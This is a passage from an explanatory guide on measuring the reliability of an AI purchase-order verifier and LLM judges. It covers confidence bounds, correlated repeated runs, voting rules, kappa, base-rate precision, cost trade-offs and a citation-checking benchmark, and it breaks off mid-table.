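If a verifier's true miss rate is *x*, the chance that it catches all *n* gaps is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Testers can work out the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5% (the ^ sign means "to the power of"):

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a verifier misses none of 30 planted gaps, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a miss. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound, here 10%.

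| Gap cases | Bound on the miss rate after no misses | Bound after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The same figures apply to false alarms if the testers count clean cases and wrong flags instead. The company can also choose the worst result it will accept and calculate how many cases it needs. To show that the verifier misses no more than 10% of the gaps in a control, the company needs 29 gap cases with no misses, or 46 with one miss. For all 12 controls, that is at least 348 gap cases. The 10% limit applies only to gaps like the ones in the suite.

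With 12 controls, some good results will be luck. If the verifier missed 9.5% of the gaps in every control, each control would have a 5% chance of a perfect score on 30 cases. The chance of at least one perfect score among the 12 would be 46%.

Once a verifier has missed several gaps, testers usually report a range around the measured rate *p*. The approximate 95% margin is:

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

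For the verifier that flagged 45 of 50 gaps, the formula gives 90% plus or minus 8 percentage points, or 82% to 98%. The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 79% to 96% here. For the same verifier's ten false alarms on 200 clean orders, it gives 2.7% to 9.0%. Halving the margin takes about four times as many cases.

### Five runs of 30 cases are not 150 cases

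Running 30 gap cases five times each produces 150 verdicts, but these provide less information than verdicts on 150 different cases would, because a verifier that overlooks a missing approval once will probably overlook it again on the same case.

The correlation within cases, *ρ*, measures how strongly this happens. At 0, the result of one run is no help in predicting the next run on the same case, beyond the verifier's average rate. At 1, every run of a case gives the same result. With *n* cases and *m* runs of each, testers divide the number of verdicts by a figure called the design effect:

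Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Equivalent independent verdicts = *nm* ÷ design effect

If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect for five runs is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 150 verdicts from 30 cases give about as much information as 50 independent ones. More runs can't raise that number above *n* ÷ *ρ*, which is 60 here. If *ρ* is 1, the number stays at 30 however many times the testers run the cases.

Two runs of each case are enough for a rough estimate of *ρ*. If *d* is the share of cases where the two verdicts differ:

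*ρ* = 1 − *d* ÷ (2*p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the testers run 100 gap cases twice, the average detection rate is 90%, and six cases get different verdicts on the two runs. Then *ρ* is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.67, and the 200 verdicts estimate the detection rate about as precisely as 120 cases run once. Repeating all 100 cases therefore helped about as much as adding 20 new ones.

This estimate can't be made if every verdict is correct, because there is no variation to measure. After 150 correct verdicts on 30 cases, the safe upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5%, not the 2% that 150 different cases would give. The same caution applies when every verdict is wrong, as when two model verifiers accepted all 24 defective network files in each of three runs.

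Cases made from the same original may also be correlated. If the testers make eight versions of each of 12 orders, and the correlation between versions is 0.3, the 96 cases give about as much information as 31 independent ones. Starting from many different orders is therefore better than repeatedly changing Dana's order.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, where they tested model judges that assess solutions to arithmetic problems. Their main experiments involved 52,988 attempted requests, but they warn readers not to treat this as the sample size. One of their two main results rests on 31 groups of solutions, and the other on 100 requests that they sent twice.

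### How often do model judges change their verdicts?

Average rates of change can be misleading because a few cases may account for most of the changed verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, and repeated each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's most common verdict on that question. But for half of the questions, the rate was at most 4% for one model and 6% for the other. For each model, eight questions had rates above 20%.

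These rates probably overstate how often a purchase verifier would change its verdict on a missing approval. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, so many of the choices were close. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the changes may come from a bias toward whichever answer came first.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs it takes to find a model's usual verdict. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure only repeatability, since the majority verdict may be wrong.

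Larger models can be inconsistent too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran each of three openly available models three times with the same instructions and settings. One task was to compare two chatbots' conversations and choose the better one or declare a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. It was more consistent when it only had to decide whether a summary agreed with its source article.

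Repeatability also depends on the form of the output. In one of Zhu and Zhang's experiments, a model ranked ten solutions from best to worst. When they sent 100 identical requests again the next day, only 78 produced exactly the same ranking. But the model chose the same top solution 95 times, and it kept 98.6% of pairs of solutions in the same order. A verifier that only passes or flags an order should therefore be more repeatable than one that ranks the week's orders by risk.

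### Rules for combining runs

The company could run its verifier several times on each order and combine the results. Suppose a single run detects 80% of gaps and wrongly flags 10% of clean orders. If the errors are independent and the company flags an order when any of three runs flags it, the rates are:

- Detection rate: 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%
- False alarm rate: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

If it flags an order only when at least two of the three runs do, the rates are:

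- Detection rate: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%
- False alarm rate: 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8%

The first rule suits a company that would lose a lot from a missed gap and has reviewers to handle the extra flags. The majority rule appears to improve both rates, but most of that improvement depends on the errors being independent.

Some gaps are harder for a verifier to detect than others. Majority voting across repeated runs helps with cases the verifier usually gets right, but makes results worse for those it usually gets wrong. For example, if the verifier detects a particular gap in only 30% of runs, a majority vote of three runs detects it 21.6% of the time.

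Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that allows for this variation, called the beta-binomial model. It treats each case as having its own chance of a correct verdict and uses *ρ* to describe how widely those chances differ. With *s* = 1 ÷ *ρ* − 1 and *b* = (1 − *p*)*s*, the chance that all three runs miss a gap is:

*b*(*b* + 1)(*b* + 2) ÷ (*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2))

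If a single run detects 80% of gaps and *ρ* is 0.5, then *s* is 1, *b* is 0.2, and the chance is 0.2 × 1.2 × 2.2 ÷ 6 = 8.8%. With independent errors, it would be 0.8%. Applying the same model to each rule gives these detection and false alarm rates:

| Flag the order if | Independent errors | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three runs flags it | 99.2% and 27.1% | 91.2% and 17.4% | 82.4% and 11.4% |
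| At least two runs flag it | 89.6% and 2.8% | 81.6% and 8.8% | 80.1% and 10.0% |
| All three runs flag it | 51.2% and 0.1% | 67.2% and 3.9% | 77.6% and 8.7% |

When the correlation between runs is 0.9, a majority vote takes three times as many runs as a single verdict and changes almost nothing. On a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the study measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the Qwen3 models it tested, and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically wrong by about eight percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation were wrong by less than one. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

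Haldar and Hockenmaier found gains of about the same size for checking summaries. They averaged the share of faulty summaries that the model flagged and the share of sound ones that it passed. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised this average from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B. The improvement is useful but small for three times as many runs.

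More runs can't help if a model doesn't distinguish between the options. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 500 samples for each measurement, or 748,000 requests in total, to see whether averaging would make one judge's rankings stable enough to meet their threshold. None of the 500 simulated tests at that size met it, so the chance of success was below 0.6% by the formula for a perfect score. Many of the solutions had almost identical scores, and averaging can't reliably order tied solutions.

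Zhu and Zhang also recommend fixing the number of runs and the rule for combining them before the test begins. Otherwise, testers can improve the score without improving the verifier. Suppose a single run detects 80% of gaps and the testers rerun the verifier once on every gap it missed. If errors are independent, the detection rate rises to 96%, but the false alarm rate stays the same because nobody reran the clean cases. If the company wants to flag an order when either of two runs flags it, the testers have to apply that rule to every case and should count the combined result as one verdict per case.

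### Cohen's kappa and the 85% that became 0.48

Two sets of verdicts can agree often by chance, especially if most cases have the same label. If 80% of the orders in a suite are clean, a verifier that passes everything agrees with the answer key 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the verifier that flagged 45 of 50 gaps and 10 of 200 clean orders, the calculation is:

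1. The verifier and the key agree on 45 gaps and 190 clean orders, which is 235 of 250, or 94%.
2. The verifier flags 22% of all orders, and the key labels 20% as gaps. If the two were unrelated, both would choose "gap" on 0.22 × 0.20 = 4.4% of orders and "clean" on 0.78 × 0.80 = 62.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 66.8%.
3. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668) = 0.82.

The verifier that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, despite agreeing with the key on 80% of the orders.

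Kappa also depends on the share of orders that have gaps. If only 5% had gaps, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a kappa of 0.61 instead of 0.82. This makes it hard to compare kappas from suites with different shares of gaps.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 model judges from nine providers. Their study covers 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. In one of these, MT-Bench, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers and chosen the first, the second or a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels 85.1% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.48. The gap between the two figures was 34 to 41 percentage points across all 21 judges.

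Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because there are three possible labels. But that can't explain all of the gap, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.78.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. The 85% figure leaves out all pairs that people labelled a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If it does, and chance agreement is about one-third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs. Part of the drop from 85% to 0.48 would then come from adding harder cases, not from correcting for chance. The company could make the same mistake by excluding disputed orders from one figure and including them in the other.

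### A verifier can be repeatable and wrong

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same cases. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, where its individual verdicts matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 99.4% repeatable and changed 12.2% of its verdicts after a swap. Both models gave stable verdicts that depended partly on which answer came first.

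The difference between repeatability and correctness is clearer on JudgeBench, a benchmark of harder questions where one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Match with its own majority verdict | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers | Kappa against the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 98.7% | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.6% | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 93.8% | 15.6% | 0.72 |

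Qwen was the most repeatable of the three models, just ahead of Claude, but Claude and MiniMax were both much more accurate. A company that chose its verifier by repeatability alone would therefore have picked Qwen, the least accurate of the three.

The purchase verifier checks one order at a time, so it has no pair of answers to swap. But it receives several documents, and the testers can rearrange them. If the verdict on Dana's order depends on whether the approval log comes before or after the quote, ten more runs with the documents in their original arrangement won't reveal the problem.

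### When to set the temperature to zero

A language model's temperature setting controls how much randomness it uses when it chooses each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, which usually makes verdicts more repeatable. In Yagubyan's study, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Changes in the order of the answers may account for some of the remaining variation.

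Identical requests can produce different results even at temperature zero. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

Zhu and Zhang measured how often repeated requests gave the same ranking by running an openly available model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Even when the server was otherwise idle, the rankings matched only 98.7% of the time. With eight other streams of requests running, this fell to 89.3%. They tested only one model on one set-up, and they don't claim that batching explains all the variation at commercial providers. One provider they considered didn't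 allow a temperature of zero.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a verdict correct. If a model is more likely to pass an order with a gap than to flag it, removing the randomness will usually make it pass that order every time. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests at zero, including those in which Qwen 3 8B was highly repeatable but often wrong.

Haldar and Hockenmaier have only weak evidence for their claim that turning off randomness reduces accuracy. Scores fell by just 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with the average single run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The difference was larger when they compared a single verdict with randomness off to the majority of three verdicts with it on.

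A temperature of zero makes sense if the company runs the verifier once on each order, because the verdict on a borderline order then depends less on chance and an auditor is more likely to reproduce it. If the company combines several runs, a higher temperature may be better, since a vote between nearly identical verdicts adds little. In either case, the testers should measure the detection and false alarm rates at the temperature the company will use. They can run a separate test at a higher temperature to find borderline orders that a temperature of zero would hide.

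### Dividing a budget between cases and runs

If every verdict cost the same, the best way to estimate an average rate would be to run as many different cases as possible, once each. But a new case usually costs much more than another run of an existing case, because someone has to create it and check its label. Qi and colleagues spent about 13 dollars on each of their planted bugs. Suppose the company's gap cases also cost 13 dollars each, a run costs ten cents, the budget is 1,000 dollars and *ρ* is 0.67, as in the earlier example.

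| Runs of each case | Cases the budget allows | Total verdicts | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 75 | 225 | 96 |
| 8 | 72 | 576 | 102 |
| 20 | 66 | 1,320 | 97 |

Eight runs give the best result in this table, but three achieve most of the gain. If the correlation were 0.95, three runs would be equivalent to about 78 independent verdicts, hardly more than a single run would give. The company therefore needs to estimate *ρ* in a small trial before it pays for many repeats.

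The cases also don't all need the same number of runs. Yagubyan suggests a first round of five to ten runs, followed by 20 to 50 runs of the cases where the verdict varies. The purchase company could start with three runs of each order and repeat only the orders that received both a pass and a flag. The extra runs would show whether the verifier flags such an order 30% or 70% of the time, which would help the developers find the cause. The testers should still calculate the detection and false alarm rates from the first three runs of every case, so that the unstable orders don't count more than the others.

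## Which numbers show that it catches gaps without false alarms?

Once testers have enough cases and runs, they should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, because a useless verifier can get a perfect score on either one alone.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every order | 100% | 100% |
| Passes every order | 0% | 0% |
| Flags 45 of 50 gaps and 10 of 200 clean orders | 90% | 5% |

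Several models in Panda's study behaved like the first verifier.

### What a single score hides

Two common scores combine the pair:

- Youden's index = detection rate − false alarm rate
- Balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of clean cases passed) ÷ 2

The verifier in the last row has a Youden's index of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of (90% + 95%) ÷ 2 = 92.5%. The two useless verifiers each have a Youden's index of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. The two measures always rank verifiers in the same order. Unlike ordinary accuracy or Cohen's kappa, they don't depend on the share of gaps in the suite.

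*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing model judges to compare how often different AI models break a rule. Youden's index is the share of a true difference in these rates that shows up in a judge's results. For example, if one department has gaps in 10% of its orders and another in 4%, the verifier above flags 13.5% and 8.4% of their orders. Its Youden's index is 0.85, so it measures the true difference of 6 percentage points as 0.85 × 6 = 5.1.

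The purchasing company has another aim, to stop individual bad orders, and a single score can mislead for that purpose. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges assess 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 clean responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on ordinary accuracy (90% to 85%), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

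Choosing A means accepting 64 more false alarms to catch 16 more violations, or four for each. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a violation costs the company, which neither score takes into account. With 83 violations and 917 clean responses, balanced accuracy weights a missed violation 11 times as heavily as a false alarm. If 1% of real orders have gaps, the ratio becomes 99 to one, regardless of the company's actual losses.

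Very different verifiers can also have the same score. These three would each check 10,000 orders, 100 of which have a gap.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Youden's index | Gaps caught | Clean orders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | 0.85 | 99 | 1,386 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 90 | 495 |
| 86% | 1% | 0.85 | 86 | 99 |

Collot and colleagues prefer a single score because two scores can leave it unclear which verifier is better. A single score is useful for shortening a long list of candidates. But when one verifier catches more gaps and another raises fewer false alarms, the company needs both rates to choose between them.

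### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of real decisions that contain a gap, and precision is the share of flags that point to one. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 orders, 1% of which have a gap. If it detects 95% of the gaps and wrongly flags 5% of the clean orders, it raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 16%.

1. It flags 95 of the 100 orders with a gap.
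2. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean orders, which is 495.
3. Of its 590 flags, 95 are real, so its precision is 16%.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, is:

Precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Base rate | Precision of the same verifier |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through the same figures for software that detects AI-written essays. A test suite with equal numbers of gap and clean cases would give a precision of 95%, which testers shouldn't report as the verifier's precision on real orders. To calculate that, they should put the suite's two rates into the formula with a base rate from real orders. To estimate the base rate, someone has to check a random sample of orders, including ones the verifier passed.

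The formula also gives the false alarm rate needed for a target share of real flags. At a base rate of 1%, at least half the flags are real only if the false alarm rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes just over 300 clean cases with no false alarms.

Many published tests have a far higher share of bad cases than occurs in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or other abnormal behaviour in agents' records. Bad cases made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors, given a random attacked session and a random normal one, rated the attacked session as more suspicious 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacked, it would still raise 12 false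 alerts for every real one.

A low base rate can also change which tool looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. The combination did better on the test set, but at a base rate of 1% its precision is 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector, because its false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

### Twelve small false alarm rates add up

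A false alarm rate of 2% on each control sounds low. But an order has to pass all 12 controls, and if the false alarms are independent, the share of clean orders with at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%

At a base rate of 1%, the verifier would wrongly flag about 2,130 of every 9,900 clean orders. Even if it detected 95% of the gaps in each control, about 4% of the orders it flagged would have a gap. To keep the false alarm rate for whole orders at 5%, each control would need a rate of about 0.4%.

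Real false alarms are rarely independent. The false-alarm rate for whole orders could be as low as 2% if the same unusual orders trigger every control, or as high as 24% if no order triggers more than one. The testers therefore can't calculate this rate from the separate rates and have to count the clean orders that received any flag.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests models that check a coding agent's actions against 23 rules. It reports both the false alarm rate for the rules and the share of clean actions that at least one rule flagged. It counts a hazardous action as missed only if no rule flagged it.

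Combining several models involves the same trade-off. In one experiment with citation checkers, flagging a record when any of 12 models flagged it caught 99.5% of the errors but also flagged 88% of the correct records. Requiring at least seven models to agree caught 78% of the errors and flagged 19% of the correct records.

### Checking 2,526 citations

That experiment comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are genuine. They published it in July and revised it in October. Conferences had begun to screen submissions for invented citations after the company GPTZero found some in 53 papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference.

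The benchmark has 2,526 citation records, 1,036 of them correct and 1,490 faulty. The faulty records cover 14 types of error, from a publication date in the future to a title with one word changed, such as "Attention Is All You Want". Most are planted, but 108 come from real incidents. Twelve language models judged the records one at a time without looking anything up. The researchers also tested a program that checks only a publication's DOI, its permanent identifier, and their own rule checker, bibtex-updater, which compares each record with several databases.

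The table shows results for some of the tools on the main set of 1,119 records. The last column assumes that 2% of real citations are faulty.

| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Youden's index | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 0.77 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.43 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.75 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.76 | 10.4% |
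| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 0.18 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.43 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.21 | 2.6% |

False alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected almost the same share of errors, but about one in nine of Opus's flags would be a real error, compared with about one in 39 of DeepSeek's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same Youden's index, although Gemini's precision is four times as high.

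A low false alarm rate isn't enough either. The DOI check had the lowest, but it detected so few errors that its precision was below that of both Claude models. Precision depends on the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, so the tools rank in the same order by precision at every base rate. But precision itself changes a great deal with the base rate, and Opus would reach 72% if 30% of the citations were faulty. The 2% base rate is itself an estimate, because reports of real incidents usually count affected papers rather than individual citations.

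Four smaller Qwen3 models flagged more than 95% of all records. The 14-billion-parameter version had a detection rate of 99.0% and a false alarm rate of 97.9%, so its flags were almost no help in identifying faulty citations.

#### Database look-ups raised both rates

When GPT-5.1 could search citation databases, the share of errors it detected rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. With bibtex-updater as an optional tool, Sonnet 4.6 detected 99.0% of the errors, but its false alarm rate was 43.1%, more than three times its rate without the tool in the same round of tests.

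Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match for it, even though every database lacks some genuine papers. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the models with three fixed rules, which they applied to searches of the same three databases.

| Flag the citation if | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
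| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| None has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The rule in the last row misses most errors because it checks only the title, and many faulty records give a real title with the wrong authors or conference. The researchers recommend flagging a citation if no database lists it or if one lists it with contradictory details. A purchase verifier that looks for Priya's approval in the log and in her emails needs a similar rule, since her approval will usually appear in only one of them.

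#### The two-stage cascade

The best results came from a cascade, in which bibtex-updater checks every record and sends the uncertain ones to a language model with search tools. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 records and sent the other 237 to the model, Sonnet 4.6, which classified 151 as faulty and two as correct and left 84 unresolved. With the unresolved records counted as flagged, the cascade detected 99.0% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 3.7%. By the formula above, about 35% of the records it flags would contain errors at a 2% base rate. On a second set of 831 records, the false alarm rate was 5.8%, which would lower that share to 26%.

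Kim and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because they designed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types. The correct records may also favour bibtex-updater, which works by searching databases, because a record scraped from the conferences entered the benchmark only if databases confirmed it. The company would have the same problem if the people who wrote its rule program also chose the test cases. The general design is still worth copying, since the language model receives only about a fifth of the records and so has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

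### The ranking depends on what counts as an error

In four of the 14 error types, the record describes a real publication inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out some authors. These four types account for 139 of the 519 faulty records in the second set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 tools and combinations in three ways with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing.

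| How the four types count | Cascade | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| As errors | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Left out | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| As correct, so a flag is a false alarm | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Counting these records as correct changed 16 of the 20 ranks and put bibtex-updater first. The cascade had flagged 99% of them and bibtex-updater 60%, so the cascade lost more when those flags became false alarms.

Conferences define hallucinated citations differently. Under the 2026 instructions for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, a citation counts as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. ICLR, another large conference, also counted citations with badly wrong details.

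The company faces the same question if the quote for a monitor is 640.00 and the order says 640.01. Under a strict reading of "the price matches the quote", this is a gap, but a buyer might call it rounding. The company should decide before the test, because a team that has seen the results can choose the definition that favors one verifier. The testers should also label such cases so that they can rescore the results if the definition changes.

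### Price the two mistakes

Most verifiers can be made stricter or more lenient, and each setting gives a different pair of rates, called an operating point. The company can choose between two operating points by putting a price on a missed gap and on a wasted review, which is the time someone spends checking a clean order. In this example, the verifier checks 10,000 orders, 100 of them with a gap, and a wasted review costs 20.

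| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 12% | 2% |
| Missed gaps | 2 | 15 |
| Wasted reviews | 1,188 | 198 |
| Total cost if a missed gap costs 1,000 | 25,760 | 18,960 |
| Total cost if a missed gap costs 5,000 | 33,760 | 78,960 |

The strict setting catches 13 more gaps but adds 990 wasted reviews, or about 76 per extra gap caught. It is cheaper only if a missed gap costs more than about 1,500. Youden's index ignores costs, so in both cases it is higher for the strict setting (0.86 against 0.83).

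The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If 5% of orders had gaps, the strict setting would need only about 15 extra reviews for each extra gap it caught, and it would be cheaper whenever a missed gap cost more than about 300. Each control may need its own setting, since a purchase from an unapproved supplier may cost far more than a weak business reason. Reviewers' time also limits the choice of setting. The strict setting sends almost 1,300 orders to review, and if the staff can handle only 500, the rest will wait or get a hurried check.

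Some losses are hard to express in money. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) suggests capping one error rate and then reducing the reviewers' work as far as the cap allows. The paper aims to avoid rejecting rare valid solutions, but the company could use the same approach to limit missed gaps. It could require a detection rate of at least 95% and then choose the setting that meets this requirement with the fewest false alarms.

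If the verifier gives a reliable probability with each verdict, the costs can decide order by order. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that a system should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least:

1 − cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

With costs of 20 and 1,000, the purchase verifier should pass an order without review only if the order is at least 98% likely to be clean. This rule fails if the probabilities are wrong, and many are. In the citation tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B both gave a median confidence of 95%, both when they were right and when they were wrong. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) instead trains a second model to estimate whether each verdict is right, then uses the costs of errors and reviews to set the threshold.

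Changing the prompt can also shift the balance between detection and false alarms. On a sample of 150 citations, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58% to 21%, but its detection rate fell from 91% to 72%.

Testers should choose the setting on one set of cases and measure it on another. Kim and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. Balanced accuracy rose from 70% to 80% on the cases they used to choose the prompt, but only to 76% on new ones.

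### Keep abstentions and failures in the total

A verifier that abstains on every difficult order can look excellent if testers leave those orders out of the score. In the main citation test, bibtex-updater gave no verdict on 154 of the 1,119 records, so there are three different results depending on how those records are counted.

| Treatment of the 154 records | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
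|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Counted as passes | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as flags | 98.7% | 14.0% |

The top row covers only the records on which the tool gave a verdict. The testers should count every order and, as with crashes, treat each abstention as the company would in practice. If abstentions go to a reviewer, the bottom row correctly shows the workload. The report should also give the number of abstentions, because a high number may mean that documents are missing.

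Technical failures need the same treatment. In another of the citation tests, DeepSeek-R1's connection failed on 151 of 448 records, including all 148 faulty ones. That left no errors to detect, so the researchers reported no detection rate for the model. In the coding-agent study, a provider error on a known violation counts as a miss.

### Did it name the right control, and which control is worst?

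Flags raised for the wrong reason can inflate the detection rate. If each of the other 11 controls has an independent false alarm rate of 2%, about 20% of orders with a missing approval will get a flag for some other reason. A verifier that never checked approvals would appear to detect about 20% of missing ones. The main detection rate should therefore count only flags that name the failed control, and the rate for any flag should be reported beside it.

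In the citation tests, checkers with high average detection rates still missed most errors of some types. GPT-5.1 detected 84% of all errors but only 45% of the records with the wrong authors. The rule checker averaged 82%, but it caught 98.5% of the wrong authors and only 44% of the invented conferences. A company that knew only the average wouldn't know where to add a second check.

With 12 controls, the verifier will often score badly on at least one by chance. If its true detection rate were 90% for every control, and each control had 30 gap cases, there would be a 60% chance that it scored 80% or lower on at least one. The testers can run new cases for the weakest control before anyone tries to repair it. If the verifier does badly on those too, the problem is probably real.

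### An example report for the purchase verifier

This invented report fits on one page. Before the test, the company set minimum detection rates of 85% overall and 80% on every control, and a maximum false alarm rate of 5% for whole orders.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| What the testers ran | Purchase verifier 2.3 with 12 controls, once per order, as in real use |
| Cases | 360 with one planted gap (30 per control) and 600 clean, including 240 valid variants |
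| Detection rate, right control named | 320 of 360, or 89% (95% range: 85% to 92%) |
| Flagged only for another control | 8 of 360 |
| Missed gaps | 22 of 360 |
| False alarm rate for whole orders | 21 of 600, or 3.5% (95% range: 2.3% to 5.3%) |
| Abstentions and crashes, all sent to a reviewer | 10 gap cases and 12 clean cases |
| Youden's index and balanced accuracy | 0.85 and 93% |
| Weakest control | Approved supplier: 21 of 30 gaps, or 70% (95% range: 52% to 83%) |
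| Most false alarms | Business reason: 12 of the 21 orders wrongly flagged |
| Repeatability | A second run changed the verdict on 31 of 960 cases |
| Disputed cases | 14, left out of the rates and listed separately |
| Base rate | 2%, from a random sample of last year's orders |
| Expected precision | 34% (20% if the base rate is 1%, 57% if it is 5%) |
| Expected work per 10,000 orders | About 730 orders to review, of which about 190 have a gap |
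| Expected misses per 10,000 orders | About 12 gaps passed, and 4 flagged for the wrong reason |
| Decision | Use for 11 controls; staff check suppliers by hand until the control passes a new test |

The overall rates meet the company's limits, but the supplier control does not. The range for false alarms also extends slightly above 5%, so the company should add clean cases to the next test.

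## How can you tell whether the verifier has changed or the decisions have?

In the example report, version 2.3 of the purchase verifier flags about 5.3% of orders when 2% of them have a gap. Suppose the share of flagged orders rises to 8% the following spring. You can't tell from that increase alone whether the orders or the verifier changed. If the verifier still behaves as it did in the test, about 5.1% of orders now have a gap, and purchasing has become much worse. If the orders are no different, the verifier's false alarm rate has risen from 3.5% to 6.3%.

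The company may also have edited the verifier's prompt, added a thirteenth control or replaced the software that extracts the approval log. A fall in flags is just as ambiguous, since staff may be following the rules or the verifier may have become more lenient.

### What to record at every run

Testers can separate these causes only if they know what produced each verdict.

| Record | Change it can reveal |
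|---|---|
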